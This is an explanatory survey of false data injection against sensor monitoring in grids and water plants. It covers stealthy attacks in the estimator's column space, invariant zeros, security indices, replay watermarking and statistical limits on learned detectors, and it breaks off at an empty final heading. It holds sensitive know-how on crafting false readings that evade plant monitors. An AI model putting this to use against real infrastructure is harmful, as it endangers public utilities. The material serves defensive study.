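# Falsified sensor data and learned control in physical infrastructure

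## How sensors, state estimators and learned controllers run a plant

Operators and automatic controllers run power grids, waterworks and chemical plants using sensor readings such as voltages, flows and tank levels. False data injection is the deliberate alteration of those readings before they reach the people or programs that use them. Control theorists and power engineers have studied it since the late 2000s. They have proved when such tampering can be detected from the data, and how many falsified sensors a monitoring program can tolerate before its estimate of the plant's state becomes wrong. Most of these proofs assume equations that describe the plant. Trained models, which learn from data instead, now do part of the monitoring and, in a few plants, part of the controlling. It is not obvious which of the proofs apply to these models.

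### The path of a reading

The basic unit of such a plant is the control loop, described in the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency. In a water tank, for example, a sensor measures the level and sends the value to a controller, often a programmable logic controller (PLC), which is a small industrial computer near the equipment. The controller compares the level with a target, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator, here a pump or a valve. Loops like this repeat at intervals ranging from a few milliseconds to a few minutes.

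Where equipment is spread over a region, a SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition) also gathers the same readings at a control centre. A server there polls the field devices at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples), stores the values, displays them to operators and raises alarms. It can also send new set points back to the field.

In a power grid, another program, the state estimator, processes the sensor readings for the people running the grid. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024), from a US national laboratory, describes the arrangement. Even a small or mid-sized transmission operator collects thousands of measurements every few seconds. The state estimator turns them into one consistent picture of the grid, which other programs use to work out, for instance, what would happen if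 a line failed. US operators must assess the grid's reliability every 30 minutes, and in practice they do it every 5. A few feedback loops run automatically, but people take most control actions. They also do some checks themselves. For example, an experienced operator will check whether the power flowing into a junction equals the power flowing out.

The effect of a false reading depends on where the attacker inserts it. If it enters between the sensor and the PLC, the automatic loop and the control centre both work from the wrong level. If it enters between the PLC and the control centre, the automatic loop still has the genuine value and only the control centre receives the false one. NIST lists inaccurate information sent to operators among the incidents a plant may face, and says an attacker might send it to hide unauthorised changes or to provoke the operators into harmful actions.

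### Estimating the state and testing the readings

The state of a plant is the small set of quantities that fix its condition at a moment. The simplest way to connect it to the readings is the static model:

z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of n state variables, z is the list of m readings, and e is the list of m measurement errors. H is a table of numbers in which each row gives the weights for combining the state variables into one meter's reading. In a tank with three level gauges, x is a single number, the true level, and H is a column of three ones. In a grid, x holds the voltage angles at the junctions, and H depends on how the lines connect them. For a grid, the linear form is an approximation. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) use it in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* because the exact nonlinear equations take a lot of computation to solve and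 do not always yield a solution. They accept that it loses accuracy on large systems. The 2009 version of their paper opened this field.

A plant normally has more meters than state variables, and because of the errors no single x fits every reading. The least-squares estimate x̂ is the x with the smallest total of squared misfits, where each misfit counts for more the more precise its meter is:

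x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W is a diagonal matrix whose entries are one over each meter's error variance, and Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped. For three equally accurate gauges measuring the same quantity, the formula gives the average of their readings.

The residual, r = z − Hx̂, is the gap between the actual readings and those expected from the estimated state. To test it, the estimator divides each gap by the standard deviation of its meter's error, squares the results and adds them up to get a single number, J. If the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, J follows, to a good approximation, a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, the number of spare readings. Engineers choose a false-alarm rate α and look up the threshold that J would exceed with probability α if nothing were wrong. *Cyber Risk Analysis of Combined Data Attacks Against Power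 System State Estimation* (2017) uses this weighted form. Liu and colleagues write the test without the weights, which is equivalent when every meter has an error variance of 1.

Suppose each of the three gauges has a typical error of 1 cm, and they read 200, 201 and 199 cm. The estimate is 200, the residuals are 0, 1 and −1, and J is 2. With two spare readings and α at 1%, the threshold is about 9.2, so there is no alarm. If the third gauge reads 211 instead, the estimate moves to 204, the residuals become −4, −3 and 7, and J rises to 74, well above the threshold. The test depends on redundant readings, because with only one gauge the estimate would equal the reading, the residual would always be zero, and the test could never raise an alarm.

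A test that runs every 5 seconds with a 1% false-alarm rate produces a false alarm about every eight minutes, which no control room would tolerate. Lowering the rate to one in 100,000 extends the interval to nearly six days, but it raises the threshold in the example from 9.2 to 23, so larger errors pass without an alarm. After an alarm, the software still has to find the bad meter. The usual method, as in *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022), is to divide each residual by its standard deviation and suspect the meter with the largest result if it exceeds 3.

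The static test treats every moment as new. If all three gauges jumped by 50 cm between two polls with the pump switched off, they would still agree with one another and J would stay small. Catching that takes a model of how the plant moves:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k)

and of how the readings depend on its state:

y(k) = Cx(k) + v(k)

Here k is the time step and, as before, x is the state. The list u contains the commands to the actuators, A describes how the state would change without commands, B describes what the commands add, and w is the disturbances that the model leaves out. In the second equation, y is the list of readings, C relates the state to the readings, as H did, and v is the sensor noise. For the tank, A is 1 (water stays where it is), u is the pump's flow, B converts that flow into centimetres per step, and w covers leaks and unmetered use.

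An estimator for this model predicts the present state from its last estimate and the last command, then shifts the prediction part of the way towards the new readings. In *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012), the detector compares the readings with this estimate and raises an alarm when the gap, or residual, exceeds a limit, which the designer again sets from a tolerable false-alarm rate. The 50 cm jump now stands out, because nothing in the model could have caused it. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) refines this by keeping a running total of small residuals, whereas the chi-squared test judges one step at a time. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* reports that Urbina and colleagues found detectors with this kind of memory preferable on industrial test beds.

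### Where trained models come in

Trained models can take over any of these jobs. Nine government agencies describe current practice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Predictive machine-learning models typically run close to the equipment. Some newer PLCs run small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection or load balancing, and models in the supervisory layer are used to detect early signs of equipment trouble. Large language models mostly run in the business network and use exported data.

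A learned anomaly detector can run beside the residual test or replace it. One common design learns to reconstruct its input. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) describes a detector of this kind for water plants. The first half of its neural network compresses the last ten time steps of all sensor values into 24 numbers, and the second half reconstructs the original window from them. Twenty-four numbers are too few to copy everything, so the network has to rely on regularities in the normal data it was trained on, such as the level rising while the pump runs. It reconstructs normal data well, but its error grows when a window breaks those regularities. The detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds the 99.5th percentile of the errors on clean validation data.

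Other detectors predict the next readings from recent ones and compare the prediction with what arrives. *Application-Aware Anomaly Detection of Sensor Measurements in Cyber-Physical Systems* covers several detectors, including one by Goh and colleagues that combines a cumulative-sum test with a recurrent neural network, a type of network that carries memory from one step to the next.

Both designs compute a residual, but they get the expected reading and the threshold from different sources. The chi-squared test derives them from H and an assumed noise distribution, and if those are right, the false-alarm rate can be calculated. The reconstruction detector above derives them from a sample of past operation. Its threshold is set so that one clean validation window in 200 exceeds it, but that rate will hold for next year's windows only if next year's operation resembles the sample. CISA and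 its partners list this kind of drift from past data among the risks.

A trained model can also be part of the estimator. *A Neural Network-Enhanced Kalman Filter for Time Series Anomaly Detection* adds a neural network to the Kalman filter, the standard predict-and-correct estimator for noisy systems, to handle plants whose dynamics and measurements are nonlinear. The detector still raises an alert when the residual is too large or the readings are too improbable under the model.

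A trained model can affect a plant most when it serves as the controller. In reinforcement learning, a program called a policy receives an observation (the recent sensor readings) and returns an action (such as a valve setting). During training, a simulator computes what the plant would do next, a reward function scores the result, and the algorithm adjusts the policy towards actions that earn more reward over time. After training, the policy is a fixed rule that turns observations into commands, and engineers connect it to the real plant.

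At an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan, operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation tower about every 15 minutes. ENEOS Materials and the automation company Yokogawa trained a policy on a simulator to take over this task. For six months, operators reviewed the policy's suggestions and entered them by hand. The policy then controlled the valves directly for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover. Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after a field test of almost a year. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that the policy has been in service for more than four years and uses about 40% less steam than manual control. In a later and larger installation, several such policies control a gas-treatment unit at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia, according to Gas Processing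 News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025).

The companies reported these figures themselves, and the difficulties they mention are weather and changing feedstock, not deliberately falsified data. ENEOS kept rule-based limits on the policy along with the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (automatic shutdown rules), and operators can switch the policy off. But these safeguards help against false readings only to the extent that they rely on sensors the attacker has not reached. The nine agencies are more cautious than these two companies and advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

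### What the attacker can reach and know

Teixeira and colleagues classify attackers by three resources: what they already know about the plant, which data they can read, and which signals they can change. A replay attack, which shows the operator old genuine readings in place of current ones, needs access to the channels but no model of the plant. An attacker at the other extreme knows the plant, the controller and the detector completely. In *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who can add false signals to both the sensor readings and the control commands. They also point out that eavesdropping, though harmless in itself, can supply the knowledge for a later attack.

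Theoretical work usually assumes a very capable attacker. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, assume that the attacker knows every parameter and the full state at all times, and has unlimited computing power. This is a sound choice for a defender who wants guarantees, because a weaker attacker can do nothing that this one cannot, but it is a poor guide to how likely an attack is. The attacker that Liu and colleagues describe needs to know the grid's current configuration, which changes with every maintenance job and normally exists only in the control centre, and to alter meters that are often physically protected. They call both requirements nontrivial and add that experienced operators may notice something odd anyway.

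An attacker who knows the plant's physics may or may not also know the weights of the network that monitors it, or the data used to train that network. Experiments with learned detectors differ considerably in how much of this knowledge they assume the attacker has.

### Undetectable and stealthy

Teixeira and colleagues call an attack stealthy if the residual stays below the alarm threshold throughout. Whether an attack is stealthy therefore depends on the detector as well as the false readings. Suppose one of the three gauges reads 2 cm high. J will usually stay under 9.2, so the attack is stealthy against the single-step test most of the time. But averaging the gap between that gauge and the other two over a hundred polls reduces the noise in the gap to about 0.12 cm, if the errors are independent from poll to poll, and the 2 cm offset is then easy to detect.

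An undetectable attack produces readings that could also have come from normal operation of the plant. If all three gauges have read 10 cm high from the start, the data match those of a tank with water 10 cm deeper. No test on the same data can tell the two cases apart, but another sensor would help.

Pasqualetti and colleagues call an attack undetectable relative to a class of monitors if every monitor in the class misses it. If the 10 cm error appears suddenly, every monitor that looks at single moments misses it, but a monitor that uses a model of the tank's dynamics detects a jump that no flow of water explains. Usage also varies. Li and colleagues use "stealthy" for a property that does not depend on the detection method, which makes it a synonym for "undetectable". The ε-stealthy attack lies between the two notions. It is hard for every detector to tell from normal data, and the number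 ε sets how hard.

A theorem about attack detection applies to every detector, including a learned one, if it concerns the data themselves. It may not carry over to learned monitors if it depends on a known model or on one particular test. If two situations yield identical readings, a neural network must give the same answer in both, just as a chi-squared test must, however much data the network was trained on. But a proof that some attack stays below a chi-squared threshold does not apply to an autoencoder, which has a different decision boundary and may catch that attack while missing others. Many results also rest on exact knowledge of H, or of A, B and C, which a trained model replaces with an approximation.

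## Which false readings cannot be detected when the plant model is known

A monitor with an exact model of its plant can still miss some false readings. Which ones it misses depends on whether it checks each set of readings alone or follows them over time.

### Readings that fit another state

Suppose an attacker adds a list of changes, a, to the readings z before the bad-data test. Liu and colleagues proved that the residual r = z − Hx̂ stays the same if a = Hc for some list of numbers c. These lists make up the column space of H, which is the set of readings that error-free meters could show for some state of the plant.

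The proof is short. The estimate from the altered readings is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because the matrices in front of c cancel. The new residual is therefore

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

The estimate is now wrong by exactly c, but the test statistic J is unchanged, so an alarm is no more likely than it would be with true readings.

Better weights or a better threshold would not help. Since z = Hx + e, the altered readings equal H(x + c) + e, which is what the meters would read, with the same errors, if the grid were in state x + c. A test that uses only this one set of readings and treats every state as equally possible cannot distinguish the two cases. A detector can do better if it also uses information about which states are likely. Liu and colleagues mention a method of this kind by Kosut and colleagues, and learned detectors can get similar information from data on past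 operation.

If a lies outside the column space, the part of it that matches some state changes the estimate without affecting the residual. The rest appears in the residual, where the test can detect it.

Power engineers already knew that some errors in the map of a grid do not show up in the residual. Liu and colleagues were the first to study how an attacker could use this weakness. They simulated attacks on standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses (junctions). On the largest grid, which has 1,122 meters, altering ten meters was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one state variable. Ten are enough because each voltage angle affects only the meters near it, so most entries of H are zero. A bigger grid is therefore not necessarily harder to attack this way.

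Besides access to the right meters, the attacker needs the current H. If the attacker works from an old version H′, the false data H′c differ from Hc by (H′ − H)c, and any part of this difference that does not correspond to a state adds to the residual. That part grows in proportion to c, so a large error in the estimate is more likely to raise an alarm than a small one. Defenders can also change the plant on purpose to make an attacker's knowledge outdated. Li and colleagues re-examine this strategy, called moving-target defence, in their 2026 paper.

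All this applies to the linear grid model (the exact nonlinear equations are discussed with the grid simulations). Liu and colleagues point out that the harm depends on what the control centre does with the wrong estimate. In the 2009 version of their paper, they sound more worried and warn that programs that use the estimate assume nearly all large errors have already been removed.

### Which meters to protect

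Suppose two meters measure the same quantity, whose true value is 10. Each meter has a typical error of 0.1, but to keep the arithmetic simple, let both errors be zero at this moment.

If an attacker changes one reading to 12, the estimate becomes 11. Each residual is 1 in size, or ten times the typical error, and J is 100 + 100 = 200. With one spare reading and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is about 6.6, so the test raises an alarm, but it does not show which meter is wrong. If the attacker changes both readings to 12, the estimate is 12, both residuals are zero, and J is zero. H is a column of two ones here, so the changes (2, 2) equal Hc with c = 2.

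If there is also a third meter that the attacker cannot alter, it still reads 10 while the others read 12. The estimate is then 11.33, the residuals are 0.67, 0.67 and −1.33, and J is about 267. This is above the threshold of about 9.2 for two spare readings, so the protected meter makes the attack detectable.

When the software then scales the residuals to find the bad meter, the genuine one scores about 16 and the two falsified ones about 8 each, so it would discard the genuine meter. The remaining two would agree exactly on 12. Engineers knew of this problem before anyone studied attacks. Liu and colleagues describe how several bad readings that agree with one another can make a good one look worst. The estimator therefore needs a list of the protected meters so that it never discards them.

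One protected meter was enough because the state was a single number. At a junction where one pipe brings in 30 litres of water a second and two pipes carry away 20 and 10, any two flows determine the third. The state therefore has two numbers, and if each pipe has a meter, there is one spare reading. If the operator protects only the meter that reads 10, an attacker can raise the other two readings to 35 and 25. The flows still balance, so comparing inflow with outflow reveals nothing. If the operator protects two of the meters, any change to the third upsets the balance.

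In general, false data in the column space go unnoticed only if they leave every protected meter unchanged. If the protected meters alone are enough to calculate the state, no such data exist. A plant with n state variables therefore needs at least n protected meters, in the right places. Liu and colleagues give the same limit in terms of the attacker, who can always pass the test by controlling more than m − n of the m meters.

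For the 300-bus grid, this means protecting roughly 300 of the 1,122 meters. Protection can consist of encrypting or authenticating a sensor's messages and improving its physical security (Shinohara, Johansson and Sandberg, 2025, *Security Index from Input/Output Data*). Doing that at hundreds of substations is expensive, so it is worth asking whether a better monitor could work with fewer protected meters.

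### Monitors that use history

Pasqualetti and colleagues distinguish three types of monitor. A static monitor, such as the bad-data test, uses a model of how the readings depend on the state and checks the readings at each moment separately. A dynamic monitor also uses a model of how the state evolves, and checks whether the whole sequence of readings fits the model. An active monitor does the same and adds a test signal to the plant.

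Their theory covers attacks on the plant itself as well as on its sensors. Let a(k) be the list of everything the attacker adds at step k:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + Fa(k)

y(k) = Cx(k) + Ga(k)

F describes how these additions affect the plant, for example through a false pump command, and G describes which readings they alter. The equations leave out noise for now.

Write y(x₀, a) for the whole sequence of readings that follows from the initial state x₀ and the attack a. An attack is undetectable for a dynamic monitor exactly when there are two initial states x₁ and x₂ such that

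y(x₁, a) = y(x₂, 0)

A plant that started at x₂ and was never attacked would have produced the same readings at every step. If no starting state could have produced the readings without an attack, a monitor with the exact model can detect this and raise an alarm.

Effects add up in a linear model, so subtracting the right-hand side from the left turns the condition into y(d, a) = 0, where d = x₁ − x₂. A hidden attack therefore exists if some state offset d and some attack a together leave every sensor at zero.

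Invariant zeros describe when this is possible. An invariant zero is a number s for which there are an offset d, not itself zero, and a pattern g with

(sI − A)d = Fg and Cd + Gg = 0

In the first equation, the offset is multiplied by s at every step, while the attack keeps the pattern g and grows or shrinks at the same rate. In the second, their effects on the readings cancel. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that undetectable attacks exist if and only if the system has an invariant zero. The size of s matters to a defender because a hidden offset grows when s is larger than 1 in absolute value and dies away when it is smaller.

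When the attacker can only falsify sensors, F is zero and the first equation reduces to Ad = sd. To stay undetected, the false part of the readings then has to follow a motion that the plant could make by itself. In the water tank, A is 1, so the only invisible error is a constant one that affects all gauges equally. In a tank that loses a tenth of its water at every step, A is 0.9. An invisible error would also have to shrink by a tenth at every step, so an error of 50 cm would be below 5 cm after 22 steps. Unstable plants, which move ever further from their set point unless a controller corrects them, are the dangerous ones because an invisible error can grow in them.

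Even these errors go undetected only if they are present from the moment the monitor starts. If the monitor already knows the state when the tampering begins, d is zero. Milošević, Teixeira and colleagues (2018), in *Actuator Security Indices Based on Perfect Undetectability*, call an attack that leaves no trace in this situation perfectly undetectable, and they point out that it must involve at least one actuator. If the attacker changes only sensor readings, the plant moves as before, and the readings differ from the predicted ones by exactly what the attacker added. So with an exact model, no noise and a known starting state, false readings alone always leave a trace.

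In an example on a 14-bus test grid, the monitor receives the power injected at every bus, the power flow on every line, and the rotor angle of one generator. An attacker can deceive a static monitor by falsifying as few as four readings. A dynamic monitor detects every falsification as long as the rotor-angle reading is genuine, even if the attacker controls all the other meters. Because the generators are coupled through the grid, a disturbance at one affects the motion of the others. The monitor can therefore work out the state of the whole grid from the history of a single rotor angle and check every other reading against that state. A static monitor would need roughly one protected meter per bus to offer the same guarantee.

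This result depends heavily on the assumptions that the model is linear and noise-free, its parameters are exact, and changes in demand are known inputs. In a real control centre, an unexplained shift in the readings may be demand that the forecast missed. Estimating the state of a whole grid from one angle would also magnify small measurement errors, which a noise-free analysis does not capture. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2011), in *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks*, explain that control centres had kept to static tests because communication channels were slow and accurate dynamic models were hard to obtain. They expected faster channels, new measuring devices and better estimates of grid parameters to remove both obstacles.

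They also consider a monitor that does not know the starting state. Its detection filter, the program that compares predicted and actual readings, begins with a guess and needs time to converge. Meanwhile it can miss a false signal that fades at least as fast as its own initial error. Noise can hide an attack for longer, because a false signal that resembles ordinary noise can escape detection even where the noise-free theory finds no undetectable attack. The next section covers the statistical bounds on how much such a signal can hide.

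Attacks on the plant itself are harder to rule out, and detecting them depends as much on where the sensors are as on how many there are. Pasqualetti and colleagues simulated a grid with three generators and six buses in which an attacker disturbs the load at two buses. The monitor measures the angle and speed of the first generator only. Some disturbances make the other two generators unstable while the first runs normally. The two disturbances affect the sensors only through the first generator, where their effects can cancel.

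If the monitor instead uses its two sensors to measure the first generator's angle and the voltage angle at the sixth bus, this bottleneck disappears. The system still has four invariant zeros, but all have negative real parts, so in the paper's continuous-time model any disturbance that remains hidden dies away.

The example follows a general rule that a defender can check on a diagram of which variables influence which, without knowing the exact parameters. The rule assumes that the monitor knows the initial state. If each point of attack has its own route to a sensor, and no two routes share a variable, hidden attacks are impossible for almost all parameter values. Without such a set of routes, hidden attacks exist whatever the parameters are.

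### Secret test signals

Pasqualetti and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole model, and prove that a monitor cannot detect more of this attacker's attacks by testing the plant, for example by changing a pump's speed slightly at random and watching the level respond. The readings under a test signal are the readings without it plus the plant's response to it. That response is the same with and without the attack, so it cancels from both sides of the condition y(x₁, a) = y(x₂, 0). An undetectable attack therefore stays undetectable under the test signal, even if the attacker does not know that signal.

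The argument assumes that the attacker adds false data to the genuine readings, which leaves the response to the test signal in them. A replay attack removes that response by replacing the genuine readings with recorded ones. Physical watermarking uses this to detect the attack. The controller adds a small secret random signal to its commands, and the monitor checks whether the readings respond to it as the plant's dynamics predict. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes the method for use against an attacker who plays back recorded data while sending harmful commands to the plant.

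Suppose a model predicts the change in a tank's level at each step with a typical error of 1 cm. The controller adds a random amount, called a watermark, to the inflow, which typically changes the level by 0.5 cm. In normal operation, the monitor includes the watermark in its prediction, so the squared gap between the predicted and reported changes averages 1 cm². If an attacker replays readings from an earlier day with the same routine commands, the reported changes contain that day's watermark while the prediction contains today's, so the average rises to 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 cm². A single step gives little evidence of the replay, but over 200 steps the average would normally stay within about 0.2 of 1 if the errors are independent, so 1.5 stands out. Without the watermark, the average would be 1 cm² with or without the replay.

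Adding a random amount makes control poorer, because the level moves more than it has to. Doubling the random amount would raise the average under replay to 3 and expose the attack much sooner, but it would also disturb the tank more. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) treats the choice of signal as a trade-off between control performance and detection. It gives a method, with a proof of convergence, for finding the best signal when the controller has to learn the plant's parameters during operation. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) also evaluates watermarks by detection rate and loss of performance, and proposes a signal built from randomly delayed estimates of the plant's state.

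*Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) describes ways to reduce the loss of control performance caused by watermarking. The controller can add the watermark only periodically. Or the sensor can add a secret signal to its readings before transmission, and the receiver can remove it before the controller uses them. This second method doesn't affect control performance, but it checks whether the message came from the sensor recently, not how the plant responded to a command.

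The two results are compatible. Watermarking forces an attacker who could otherwise have replayed recorded sensor data to learn the plant's model as well. Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude that replay attacks are not the worst case, and a defence that stops them should not count as protection against an attacker who knows the plant well. Milošević and colleagues note that a perfectly undetectable attack can be prepared in advance from the model alone, but is therefore fragile when the model contains errors.

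### The security index

Full protection of a large grid is rarely affordable, so operators need to know which sensors are most exposed. The security index, which Sandberg and colleagues introduced for power grids in 2010, is a measure of this. The index of a meter is the smallest number of meters that an attacker has to alter in order to change that meter's reading without affecting the residual. In symbols, it is the smallest possible number of non-zero entries in Hc, among all c that make the entry for that meter non-zero. For the examples above, the values are:

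| Arrangement | Index of each unprotected meter |
|---|---|
| One meter on one quantity | 1 |
| Two meters on one quantity | 2 |
| Three meters on one quantity | 3 |
| Three meters on one quantity, one of them protected | infinite |
| Pipe junction with three meters | 2 |
| Pipe junction, one meter protected | 2 |
| Pipe junction, two meters protected | infinite |

An index of 1 marks a meter with no backup, whose reading the estimator has to accept. An infinite index means that no combination of unprotected meters lets an attacker falsify the reading undetected. The junction shows why counting protected meters can mislead, since protecting the first meter doesn't change the index of the other two. Milošević and colleagues report that the index is hard to calculate for large grids. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a manageable time. A fast method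 gives an upper bound, which is exact in several cases of interest.

For plants with dynamics, some authors use a single index for the whole system, which is the smallest number of sensors an attacker has to falsify to remain undetectable. *Linear system security* (2017) gives the example of a system with seven sensors and an index of 5, where any false data on four or fewer sensors can be detected. *Vulnerability of linear systems against sensor attacks* (2016) compares this to error-correcting codes, which add redundant symbols to a message so that the receiver can detect when a few symbols change. The section on resilient estimation covers recovering the correct state, which takes more redundancy than detecting false data.

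*On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) shows that this index is the smallest number of sensors that respond to any one of the plant's natural motions (in symbols, the fewest non-zero entries in Cv, where v is an eigenvector of A). Its example is a machine with three rotating masses joined by flexible shafts. Three sensors measure the angles of the masses, and two measure the twist between neighbours. A test that uses readings from a single moment could miss false readings of the first mass's angle and the twist beside it, because together they look as if only that mass had turned. A dynamic monitor would detect them, because a mass that really turned alone would spring back. The natural motion that affects the fewest sensors is a turn of the whole assembly, which changes all three angles and neither twist, so the index is 3.

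Milošević and colleagues also define an index for each actuator, which is the smallest number of sensors and actuators, including that actuator, that an attacker needs for a perfectly undetectable attack. Adding an unprotected sensor raises the index by one or leaves it unchanged, and adding a protected sensor never lowers it. Adding an actuator never raises the index and may lower it. Engineers add backup actuators so that the plant survives a failure, but this safety measure conflicts with security because each one may give an attacker another way to cancel the attack's effect on the sensor readings.

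The index does not measure how much damage an attack would do, and it can change abruptly with small changes in the plant. In an example by Milošević and colleagues, a plant has one actuator and one protected sensor, linked only through a coupling of strength 0.01 between two state variables. The sensor responds to the actuator, so the index is infinite. If the coupling is zero, the sensor never responds, and the index is 1. With ordinary sensor noise, the two plants would look almost the same to a monitor, even though the index treats the first as perfectly safe and the second as completely exposed. An actuator can therefore have an infinite index even when it barely affects the sensors.

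To avoid this fragility, Milošević and colleagues propose a robust index that depends only on which variables influence which. It is quick to calculate even for large systems and does not change when a parameter drifts. Because it is an upper bound on the exact index, a low value means that every plant with the same structure also has a low exact index. The exact index can still be low when the robust index is high, since an attacker who knows the exact parameters may need fewer components. Milošević and colleagues also prove that adding sensors in suitable places always raises the robust index, and that a fast approximate method finds placements within a known bound of the best possible one.

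## How well any detector can do, learned or not

The previous section proved that some attacks leave a trace in the readings and others leave none. In a noisy plant, most false readings leave a trace that noise could also have produced. The probability distributions of the readings with and without an attack limit how reliably any detector, whether a chi-squared test or a neural network, can tell an attack from noise.

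### Two distributions of readings

Let P be the distribution of readings in normal operation, and Q their distribution under a particular attack. "Readings" means everything the detector receives, so an hour of data from fifty sensors counts as a single draw from P or Q. P reflects both sensor noise and how often the plant is in each state, so false readings that are perfectly consistent with one another can still be improbable under P if they describe an unusual state.

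Any detector raises an alarm on some set A of possible readings. Its false-alarm rate is P(A) and its detection rate is Q(A). A detector that ignores the readings and raises an alarm at random 10% of the time has a rate of 10% for both, so the useful measure is the difference, Q(A) − P(A).

The total variation distance is the largest gap that any set can achieve:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of [Q(A) − P(A)]

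The best set contains the readings that are more likely under Q than under P. TV is one minus the area that lies under both density curves. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If TV is 0.3 and the false-alarm rate is 1%, no detector can catch this attack more than 31% of the time.

For long records, TV is hard to calculate. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is usually easier:

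KL(Q‖P) = ∫ q log(q/p)

The logarithm is the natural one. The ratio q/p is how much more likely a reading is under attack than in normal operation, and its logarithm measures the evidence for an attack. KL is the average of this evidence during an attack. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For independent readings the evidence adds up, so n readings from the same source have n times the divergence of one.

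### From divergence to a limit on detection

To connect the two measures, let B = ∫√(pq), which is another way to measure overlap. At every point, pq is the smaller density times the larger one. The area under the smaller is 1 − TV, and the area under the larger is 1 + TV, because the two areas must add up to 2. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

B² ≤ (1 − TV)(1 + TV) = 1 − TV²

B is also the average, under Q, of √(p/q), which equals exp(−½ log(q/p)). An average of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

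B ≥ exp(−KL/2)

Squaring this and combining it with the first result gives the limit on every detector:

Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL))

This is the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, recommends it over the better-known Pinsker inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), which is useless once KL reaches 2 because its right-hand side is then at least 1. Pinsker's bound is tighter for small divergences, up to a KL of about 1.594 according to *On f-Divergences* (2018).

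### Why training cannot beat the limit

The limit holds for every alarm set A. A trained network with fixed weights has such a set, so its gap cannot exceed TV. More training data or a larger network changes A but not P or Q. If the network adds randomness, its gap is an average over several sets, so it is still at most TV. If the network keeps learning during operation, its alarm still depends only on the readings so far, and the limit applies to the whole record of readings.

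By the data processing inequality, no calculation on the readings, including any intermediate step in a network, can increase the divergence between the normal and the attacked case. The proof uses the chain rule, by which the divergence of a pair equals the divergence of one member plus the average divergence of the other given the first. For the pair made up of the readings and the network's output, starting with the readings gives the divergence of the readings alone, because the output is the same function of the readings in both cases and adds nothing. Starting with the output gives the divergence of the output plus a term that cannot be negative. The output's divergence is therefore at most that of the readings.

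*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses this inequality to derive bounds of the Bretagnolle-Huber type for any event, such as an alarm. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, Khazraei and Pajic (2023) define a detector as any mapping from the readings received so far to "alarm" or "no alarm", which implicitly includes learned detectors.

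### A small constant bias

Suppose a sensor measures a quantity whose true value the monitor knows, with independent, normally distributed errors. An attacker adds a constant bias of δ = 0.1 standard deviations, which is far too small to notice in a single reading. For n readings, the standard formula gives

KL = nδ²/2

In this case TV has an exact value too, 2Φ(δ√n/2) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column gives the best possible detection rate if the operator accepts 1% false alarms.

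| Readings | KL | Limit √(1 − exp(−KL)) | Best possible gap (TV) | Best detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.997 | 0.89 | 80% |

With a reading every 5 seconds, 100 readings take about 8 minutes and 1,000 take 83 minutes. Observing for longer helps the defender a lot here. If the errors of neighbouring readings were positively correlated, the evidence would build up more slowly.

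Achieving the gap of 0.38 between the detection and false-alarm rates at 100 readings requires a false-alarm rate of 31%, which is too high for a control room. At realistic false-alarm rates, applying the data processing inequality to the alarm itself gives a tighter limit. With a KL divergence of 0.5 and 1% false alarms, it limits the detection rate to 22%, whereas the general limit on the gap allows 64%. The best possible detector achieves 9%.

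The optimal detector averages the readings and compares the average with a threshold. A chi-squared test that adds up the squares of the same 100 errors does much worse, with a best gap of about 0.03, because squaring removes the signs that show the errors lean in one direction. A learned detector could therefore improve a lot on a standard test and still fall well short of the limit. But the averaging test is best only because it suits this attack. The best test for any attack compares q with p, and a defender normally does not know q. A detector trained only on normal data does not learn q either.

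### When watching longer stops helping

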